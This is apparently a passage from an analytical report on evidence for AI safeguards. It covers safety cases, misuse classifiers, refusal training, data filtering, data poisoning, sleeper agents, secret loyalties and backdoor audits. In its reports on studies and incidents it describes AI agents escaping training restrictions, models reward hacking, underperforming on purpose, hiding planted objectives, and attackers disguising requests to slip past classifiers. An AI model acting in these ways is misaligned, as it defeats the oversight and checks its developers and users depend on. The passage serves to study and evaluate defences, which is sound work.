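But the attempts probably aren't independent. Suppose that half of all harmful requests get through on the first try and the other half never do. The success rate after ten attempts is again 50%, but it is still 50% after a hundred. If attackers learn nothing from their failures, the ten-attempt figure is compatible with anything from 50% to 99.9% over a hundred attempts. Developers could narrow this range by publishing their results for one, ten and a hundred attempts.

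Skilled attackers learn from earlier attempts and can share methods that work, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. Providers of hosted models can respond by closing accounts and fixing the weakness, but nobody can limit attempts on an open-weight model that an attacker has downloaded. The result of a ten-attempt test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts a real attacker would get and what each would cost.

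### Layers with the same blind spot

Layered safeguards protect much less well when they share a weakness, and testing each one alone can miss this. Suppose an AI system has three safeguards and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Now suppose that the 10% includes a blind spot that all three share, covering 2% of attacks. Those attacks always succeed. Among the other 98%, each safeguard misses about 8.2%, so the overall rate is

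0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2.1%, which is some twenty times the rate for independent safeguards. Each safeguard would have exactly the same score as before if testers examined it separately.

The remedy is to test the safeguards together as well as separately. Developers already do both, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Separate tests make it easier to locate a weak component, and combined tests can expose weaknesses that appear only when components interact. In the example, 3,000 attacks on the complete system would produce about 60 successes rather than three, so the developer would notice the shared weakness at once.

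This works only if the test attacks include some from the blind spot. If the testers have overlooked the same kind of attack as the designers, the combined test will also show no failures. Butler and Finelli objected similarly to a popular method in aviation, in which separate teams write several versions of a program so that an error in one will not bring down the aircraft. They argued that experiments could not confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates, and that the informal arguments for assuming independence were too weak.

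### How a safety case is built

No single test result can settle whether a system is safe enough, so developers need a way to combine many kinds of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that they use safety cases, as other safety-critical industries already do. A safety case is an argument that begins with a claim about a particular system and use, such as "giving the public access to this model will not significantly increase the risk of a certain kind of attack". The developer divides this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

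*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The first is that the system is incapable of causing one. The second is that it is capable, but control measures are strong enough to prevent it. The third is that the system is trustworthy even though it could do the harm. The fourth applies to much more powerful systems, for which developers might eventually defer to AI advisers with a record of credible judgement. Inability is the easiest to support with tests, but that argument fails as soon as the model becomes capable enough. Developers then need evidence about control or trustworthiness, where rare failures matter most.

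A later paper with Clymer as lead author, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), presents a safety case for an AI assistant that could help novices cause harm. Its evidence comes from an evaluation that estimates how much time users would have to spend looking for ways around the safeguards. An "uplift model" then converts this time into an estimate of risk.

1. The developer estimates the existing risk without the assistant, from the time it takes to cause the harm and the number of novices willing to spend that long.
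2. The developer estimates the risk with the assistant available, and uses the results of the safeguard evaluation to work out how far the safeguards reduce it.
3. The developer subtracts the existing risk from the risk with safeguards. The difference is the additional risk from releasing the assistant.

The numbers in this example are invented. Without an AI assistant, a novice needs 12 months for a harmful project, and ten people a year are willing to spend that long. With an assistant that has no safeguards, the project takes three months, and 100 people are willing. The safeguard evaluation indicates that getting around the safeguards takes another six months, for a total of nine, and 20 people would persist.

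| Situation | Time needed | People who would persist | Increase over no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 months | 10 | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 months | 100 | 90 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 9 months | 20 | 10 |
| Safeguards, after someone publishes a quick way round them | 3 months | 100 | 90 |

The developer can multiply these numbers by the average harm each person would cause, in deaths or money, to get an expected annual loss. If getting round the safeguards took nine months or more, a novice would gain nothing by using the assistant, so releasing it would add no risk of this kind. The safeguards would still not be foolproof, because a patient attacker could beat them.

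This is a more achievable goal than a failure rate of one in a billion. It also makes the results for repeated attempts easier to interpret. A 50% success rate is a serious problem if ten attempts take an afternoon, but it is less worrying if the attacker loses an account and a week's work with every failed attempt.

The model's least reliable estimate is probably how many people would persist. Few people have attempted the worst crimes, so there is little data on how much effort would deter others. Paid testers may also give up sooner than a determined attacker, or be more skilled than the novices they stand in for. The last row of the table shows how much the estimated benefit depends on the safeguards staying secret and up to date. One published method for bypassing them can undo most of that benefit overnight, so a developer has to keep revising the estimate after release.

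The model is hard to apply to a misaligned system. Novices may give up when a task takes too long, but there is no reason to expect an AI agent to do the same, and there is no population of past agents from which to estimate the risk.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI applied the idea to misalignment in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), after its agents had escaped their restrictions in several incidents. The post calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

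The documentation has to cover three technical subjects.

- **Alignment training.** Staff and AI agents review the training tasks for flaws that would reward a model for cheating. Developers also track whether the model recognises tests and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) explains that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to evade the monitors that read this reasoning.
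- **Containment.** Developers repeatedly attack the closed environment in which the model runs, using versions of the model from the same training run, and repair whatever they find. They keep records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** A live system watches for misaligned actions and sends urgent alerts to a person on duty. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the training run stops automatically.

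Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail on how people are supposed to review the argument. A member of another team writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a flaw that could invalidate the argument, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

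These guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training environment. This is a severe test of containment, and an escape would be valuable information. If the teams fail, OpenAI learns that today's strongest models did not find a way out, which is weaker evidence about the model now in training.

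### When the developer writes the argument

The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes them. The developer chooses the claims and tests, has most of the evidence, and earns money if the system is judged safe. A malicious developer could invent evidence, and even an honest one may neglect inconvenient tests when a launch is due. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches. He resigned in 2026 and wrote that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

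One argument for having developers write the safety case, the argument that a system is safe, is that they know most about the system. It also puts the burden of proof on them, whereas if a regulator wrote it, the developer could leave the regulator to find every flaw. These are good reasons when an independent reader can refuse permission, but otherwise the developer judges its own argument.

OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes partly address this problem. The reports require someone to look for weaknesses, and the vetoes let a single executive stop a run. But the dissenters and the executives all work for the company. Mowshowitz would extend the vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He calls the guidelines a good list, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries that safety arguments based on a list of risks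 leave out any danger nobody has thought of.

Outside checks would be a stronger reply, but they appear to be rare in the research literature as well as in companies. *Epistemic Norms* examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim, though nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties. With so few papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers.

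In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the assessments will complement its safety cases. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The first three claims are that something is absent, which is hard to prove. The fourth is easier to test, because researchers can plant examples of such reasoning and count how many the monitors catch.

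Transluce will receive some of the safety case documentation and review OpenAI's own alignment tests, but the pilot will last only six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, 2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed.

Critics object that OpenAI still controls too much. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, and chooses which employees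 Apollo may interview. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Time is another constraint. Outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

The terms give the assessors some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess. This protects readers from a misleadingly favourable result better than a safety case that only the developer has checked. But as Mowshowitz notes, none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Outsiders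 still have to trust the company if a safety case claims that someone will answer every urgent alert in time.

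## Experiments on safeguards against misuse

A safety case for a powerful model needs measurements of how well its safeguards work. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a review by Isabella Duan and colleagues for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, groups the leading developers' safeguards into five practices: filtering the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and evaluating it before release. Filtering and refusal training change the model, while monitoring and access control apply once people are using it. Evaluations help developers decide whether to release a model and which other safeguards it needs. The review covers cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but much of the experimental evidence comes from biology.

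### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training is the main way developers reduce biological risks from language models, according to *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026). Developers give the model examples of requests it should decline, with good refusals to imitate. People, or another AI system following written principles, then rate the model's answers, and further training rewards the kinds of answers that score well.

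According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed that Muse Spark, released in April 2026, refuses 98% of requests about biological weapons. This figure is an average over a set of test requests, so it does not measure how likely a user is to succeed by repeatedly rewording the same request. If each rewording had an independent 2% chance of success, 35 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. Against earlier models, skilled attackers often needed only ten attempts.

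Refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) cites an argument by Qi and colleagues (2024) that safety training often changes only the first few words of a reply. The audit therefore checks whether internal features associated with the hazard are still active while a model refuses. The refusal is probably more robust if they are suppressed, but if they are active, a different framing of the request may be enough to get an answer. The measure is useful, but the full internal analysis covered only two small models, so it cannot establish how far the leading models suppress these features when they refuse.

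Retraining can also remove refusals from an open-weight model, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. Researchers usually measure a safeguard's resistance by counting the retraining steps it withstands before the dangerous ability returns. The online forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports that refusal training fails within a few steps. A method called TAR, which trains a model specifically to resist such retraining, lasts for hundreds of steps.

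### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can instead remove dangerous text from the training data, so that attackers have less knowledge to recover. Some but not all members of the Frontier Model Forum include this in their safety frameworks, according to the Forum's issue brief on biological misuse.

The main evidence that filtering helps open-weight models comes from an experiment called Deep Ignorance, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. According to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the team wanted to know whether a model could be prevented from learning about biological threats in the first place. They trained some models on data that had passed through a weak or a strong filter, and others on unfiltered data. Then, to simulate an attack, they retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), about as much text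 as two thousand long books. At intervals they tested the models with questions that served as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats.

The filtered models held out far longer than models with other protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts their resistance at more than ten times that of safeguards added after the main training. Since a few dozen examples can undo refusal training, this suggests that removing a model's refusals is much easier than teaching it a dangerous subject left out of its training data. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different experiments and removing refusals is a different task from teaching knowledge.

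Filtering fails when the user can supply the missing information. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model can still use dangerous text that someone puts in the prompt. An agent with access to the web might find the text on its own. The model also keeps its general scientific ability, which it may use to work out some of what the filter removed. The Forum gives the example of a model combining ordinary chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques.

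Training sets are also so large that filtering will probably miss some harmful material, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Second Key Update*. They add that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. This is fortunate, because complex abilities are more dangerous. Filters have also become more precise. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes work in which filtering individual tokens worked better than discarding whole documents.

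Results for language models may not carry over to models that learn from DNA and protein sequences. Developers of some of these models leave the sequences of dangerous pathogens out of the training data. But researchers from Princeton, the company Scale and other organisations found that harmful knowledge can persist in the hidden layers of such a model, and that common techniques can recover it. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives Evo 2 as an example of a model that anyone can download and modify.

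A developer who has already trained a model can try "unlearning", further training meant to erase the model's knowledge of a subject. This is cheaper than starting again with filtered data, but many unlearning methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it, according to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum also warns in its brief that a little retraining on the subject can bring the knowledge back.

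None of these experiments gives a permanent guarantee. The title of a 2026 paper states the problem: *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. An attacker with enough text, computing power and skill can teach a model whatever its developer left out. Skill may soon be the smallest of these obstacles. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents could help more people retrain biological models on the data their developers removed.

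Developers of open-weight models should therefore attack their own models in this way before release. The Singapore Consensus finds that few do, and that nobody yet has a rigorous method for estimating the worst result.

### Monitoring with classifiers

A company that hosts its model can also check each conversation for signs of misuse, usually with a classifier, a program that scores text by how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is too high, the system blocks the exchange. The best-documented experiments are those of the AI company Anthropic on its "Constitutional Classifiers".

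Constitutional classifiers are named after a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate many examples, which developers use to train the classifiers. They can generate new examples when the rules change. The original system, which Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that checked the model's reply as it was being generated. The system refused 0.38% of real requests and required 23% more computation, both of which made it harder to use in a product.

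It also had a structural weakness, because the second classifier saw the reply without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could hide a request in harmless material or have the model answer in disguised language. These tricks also made the model perform worse. In two cases the Anthropic team measured, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one and 49% in the other. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

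The team first replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute than the older system. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that only about a tenth of conversations had to go through both.

The final version uses a "linear probe" for the first check. As a language model writes, it produces long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Since the model has already produced the numbers, this costs almost nothing. By the team's estimate for one open model, a probe needs about 380,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas even a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also reads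 the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*.

Another advantage of the probe is that its scores on recorded attacks agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the classifier are therefore less likely to miss the same attacks. In a set of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe alone missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and combining it with a classifier lowered that rate further. However, those attackers had not been trying to deceive a probe.

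In the harder test, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system. The attackers had to find a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk failure if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attack queries | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries | Real requests refused |
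|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, prompt and reply checked separately | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Reply checked together with prompt | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then expensive one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing cost is large and well supported. The final system also refused only one real request in 2,000 during a month's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. (The older design in the table is a newer build than the one that refused 0.38%, so on a like-for-like comparison the improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests.)

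The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. A single failure in 198,000 queries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 24 per million, which is above the rate measured for the older design. If the two designs were equally easy to break, a difference this large in the new one's favour would still turn up about one time in seven. The team also reports that nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Testers had found four such methods against the older design, but in 3.5 times as many queries, so at the same rate a test of this size would produce only about one. The models, questions and payments also changed between tests. The results do make it unlikely that Anthropic achieved its large cost savings by making the system much worse.

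Paid volunteers may also not be the strongest attackers. No participant in the reward scheme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the third system in the table. Experts outside the scheme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A developer who had relied on the scheme alone would have been too confident in the system's safeguards.

Other companies use similar arrangements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first runs a quick check for conversations about biology, and sends only those to a classifier that needs more computing power. Providers can also watch an account over weeks for repeated attempts to get sensitive information. That may catch someone who divides a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, though the Frontier Model Forum points out in its brief that the person can spread the questions over several accounts.

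Filters that reduce misuse can also block too many harmless requests. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a general-purpose filter, Llama Guard, on a Gemini model. Llama Guard cut the rate of harmful responses from 50.7% to 7.4%, but it also blocked 11.3% of 300 harmless questions about proteins. The paper's own filter, built on a model trained on biomedical text, blocked only 1.0% of those questions. It still detected 92.0% of harmful requests that attackers presented as legitimate research.

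### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Evaluations before release are meant to determine how much protection a model needs. Members of the Frontier Model Forum test whether a model has passed a threshold for dangerous abilities. If it has, they add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Many of the tests are written questions about biology. Leading models now outscore experts on some of them, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model can help a beginner do laboratory work.

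Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of that difference. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

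The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Results on individual tasks tended to favour the AI group. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*P* = 0.059). The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step.

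The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%, roughly a quarter of the time.

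They therefore combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task without help, the best estimate with AI would be 28%, but anything from 15% to 52% would fit the data. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it still gives a better idea of the uncertainty than just saying that AI made no significant difference.

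The participants' behaviour helps explain the modest result. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because watching is an easier way to learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like. For the cloning task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not spot the errors. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group's belief that the models were helping declined.

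The need for manual skill still applies with later models, at least until AI can demonstrate a technique or take over the equipment. A newer model that scores higher on written questions will not necessarily help a novice more, which is probably the trial's most durable lesson. The estimate of 1.4 doesn't carry over to later models, because better models can correct errors such as wrong sequences and wrong materials. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biological systems released since the trial already make fewer of these errors. Agents can also operate software that novices could not use before. GovAI's paper on coding agents predicts that this will make specialised biological tools more accessible to beginners and let experts test far more designs. The trial tested only novices, so it doesn't measure the effect on experts.

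The trial may overstate the danger in other respects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set anything up or join the separate tasks into one project. A real novice would need to do all of this, possibly in secret. The trial tested chat assistants from mid-2025, and its results have a wide margin of error. Hong and colleagues advise against using the results as an estimate of the worst case, and it would be equally wrong to cite them as proof that safeguards are unnecessary.

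Such trials are also slow. The models changed during this one, when participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The results appeared six months after the last session. Developers who want to know before release how much a new model helps novices will usually have to rely on quicker, less realistic tests.

### The dual-use problem

Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also has legitimate uses. Knowing how pathogens work helps researchers develop vaccines, and being able to find flaws in software helps people repair it as much as it helps others attack it.

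Suppose 10,000 people ask a model the same question about a virus, and one of them intends harm. A filter that sees only the question must treat them all alike. If the model answers, it helps the malicious user along with the other 9,999. If it refuses or gives a deliberately vague answer, nobody gets a useful one. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the questions are identical. This is a practical form of the result by Mattsson and colleagues that Großmann cites.

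*BioSecBench-Refusal* found signs that current systems screen for biological hazards crudely. Its tests include 46 fictional but realistic scenarios with a concealed biological hazard, and routine tasks adapted from published research whose wording sounds suspicious. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, and the pattern suggested that the filters reacted more to alarming words in the prompt than to the actual risk. When the filters let a request through, the agents sometimes identified the hidden hazard themselves.

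A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate for a few professions. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If, hypothetically, 1% of a model's traffic concerned biology and all refusals were of biology requests, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that one in 20 of those requests was refused. Developers could publish each field's actual share of traffic.

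Access control relies on finding out more about the user. A provider can release a model first to selected researchers, block users in countries under sanctions, or ask for proof of identity before unlocking sensitive abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's brief found staged release and sanctions screening in some members' safety frameworks, but classed identity checks as experimental or proposed. There seems to be no experiment on access control comparable to the classifier tests. Such an experiment would have to measure how many malicious users get past the checks and how many honest ones give up.

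Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of honest researchers can prove who they are and 5% of malicious users can pass with a stolen identity. Requiring proof then blocks 10% of the honest researchers and 95% of the malicious users. No filter that sees only the question could separate the two groups this well. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* makes a similar case against unlearning, which takes knowledge away from everyone.

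The title of that paper is an overstatement, though, because identity checks cannot protect an open-weight model. They also establish who a user is but not what the user intends, so a qualified scientist who wants to cause harm would pass. Stopping that person requires safeguards outside the AI system. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check their customers, but according to the Frontier Model Forum's brief, the law did not require these checks and some companies did not do them.

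## Experiments on purposes hidden by a developer

Refusal training, data filters and classifiers all depend on the developer who installs them, so nobody can rely on them if the developer is malicious. Users then need another way to find out whether a model has a hidden purpose. Researchers study this by planting hidden purposes in models and measuring how often other people find them.

### How little data a backdoor needs

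Data poisoning means slipping malicious examples into the data from which a model learns. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A hundred malicious documents were too few to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

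The backdoor was fairly harmless, since it made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. In a second series of experiments, on a model partway through its training, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The team tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, only in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. There too, the number of malicious examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The results leave open whether 250 documents in the initial training could plant a harmful behaviour that survives later safety training, and whether the number stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

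A complicated purpose also takes more data to plant than a fixed response to a fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted "secret loyalties", which make a model covertly promote the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. Their models encouraged users to take extreme action in favour of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. A simple backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. The loyalty needed about 60,000 training conversations and still appeared in only 70% of the conversations where it should have.

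The figure of 250 matters most for an outsider or a single employee who can contribute only a little data, because a malicious developer who controls the whole training run doesn't need to limit the amount of poisoned data. Bengio and colleagues infer from the figure that poisoning a model could take far fewer resources than building robust defences.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes planted behaviour, which would let an honest company clean a suspect model by retraining it. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts, they trained models to be helpful during evaluation and harmful when the context changed, for example when the prompt gave a different year. The safety training in use at the time did not remove the harmful behaviour. Training the models against attacks could even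 hide it, which is worse than having no effect because the developer may believe that the problem has gone.

Later work has been more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that linear probes, the same low-compute readings of a model's internal activity that Anthropic uses against misuse, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%. Some probes worked without any examples of the trigger. Another method, targeted latent adversarial training, made it easier to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

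The probes' success depends partly on how the developer planted the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on 40 language models. The best probes averaged 99.8% when the training examples put the malicious response straight after the trigger, but 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later in the text. A malicious developer could choose the arrangement that is harder to detect, and could also train the model against a known probe.

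Detecting that a backdoor has been triggered is also easier than disabling it. In a harmless language-switching test, *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response.

Probes of this kind detect a backdoor only when someone uses its trigger. They help a company that runs the model on its own computers and can block the response in time, but not a buyer who wants to know beforehand whether the model has a backdoor.

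### Searching for a planted objective

The best-known test of such an inspection is an "auditing game" by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025). One group trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four other teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger add that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, could recover the objective.

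Three of the four teams succeeded, which is a good result for a first attempt, but the experiment tested only one model with one objective. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, the true success rate could be from 19% to 99%. In a later auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only chat with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

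Human teams also can't repeat a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

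| Tools the agent had | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a control meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus results from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

These percentages overstate the agent's accuracy, because an investigation counted as a success if any one of the ten guesses was right. The score also does not measure false alarms. An agent required to name ten suspicions would name ten even for a model with no hidden purpose, and the "honesty" control led models to confess to faults they did not have.

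How the developer trained the model mattered as much as the tools. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no extra tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Tools for examining the model's internals helped on the easiest group but tended to hurt on the better-concealed ones. Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to interpret it. When one model cheated on programming tests, its internal features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might avoid some of these failures. But the planted behaviours came from brief, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a purpose that a developer builds in from the beginning.

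The secret loyalties were harder still to find. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their models, with 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of prior knowledge. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured found nothing, even when they knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. Once they knew the politician, the best result was 17%, or 3% for models trained on a more diluted mixture of data. These tests were small, and 30 clean answers can't rule out a failure rate below 10%. But an auditor who has to search for every possible purpose at once won't have many more answers for each.

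### Scanning models for backdoors

A scanner checks a model for signs of tampering without anyone having to guess the hidden purpose first. The largest effort to build one was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted detectors, and government evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen.

Reese and colleagues report that the teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models, where a backdoor changes the parameters too little to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to the input that would cause it. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

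In one round on language models, which included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, the four best detectors ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. When the organisers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst was roughly as good as guessing. A backdoor that works half the time may be enough for an attacker if many people use the model. In an earlier question-answering round, however, detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones.

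False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models sometimes learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look like planted triggers. Detectors also tended to fit the details of one round and were very sensitive to changes in training settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that examines how further training has changed a model's parameters. It also raised false alarms, wrongly flagging two of six clean models, both trained more slowly than the models used to set its threshold. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in the test. However, no false alarms in six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%, and the correction was a response to the two earlier errors.

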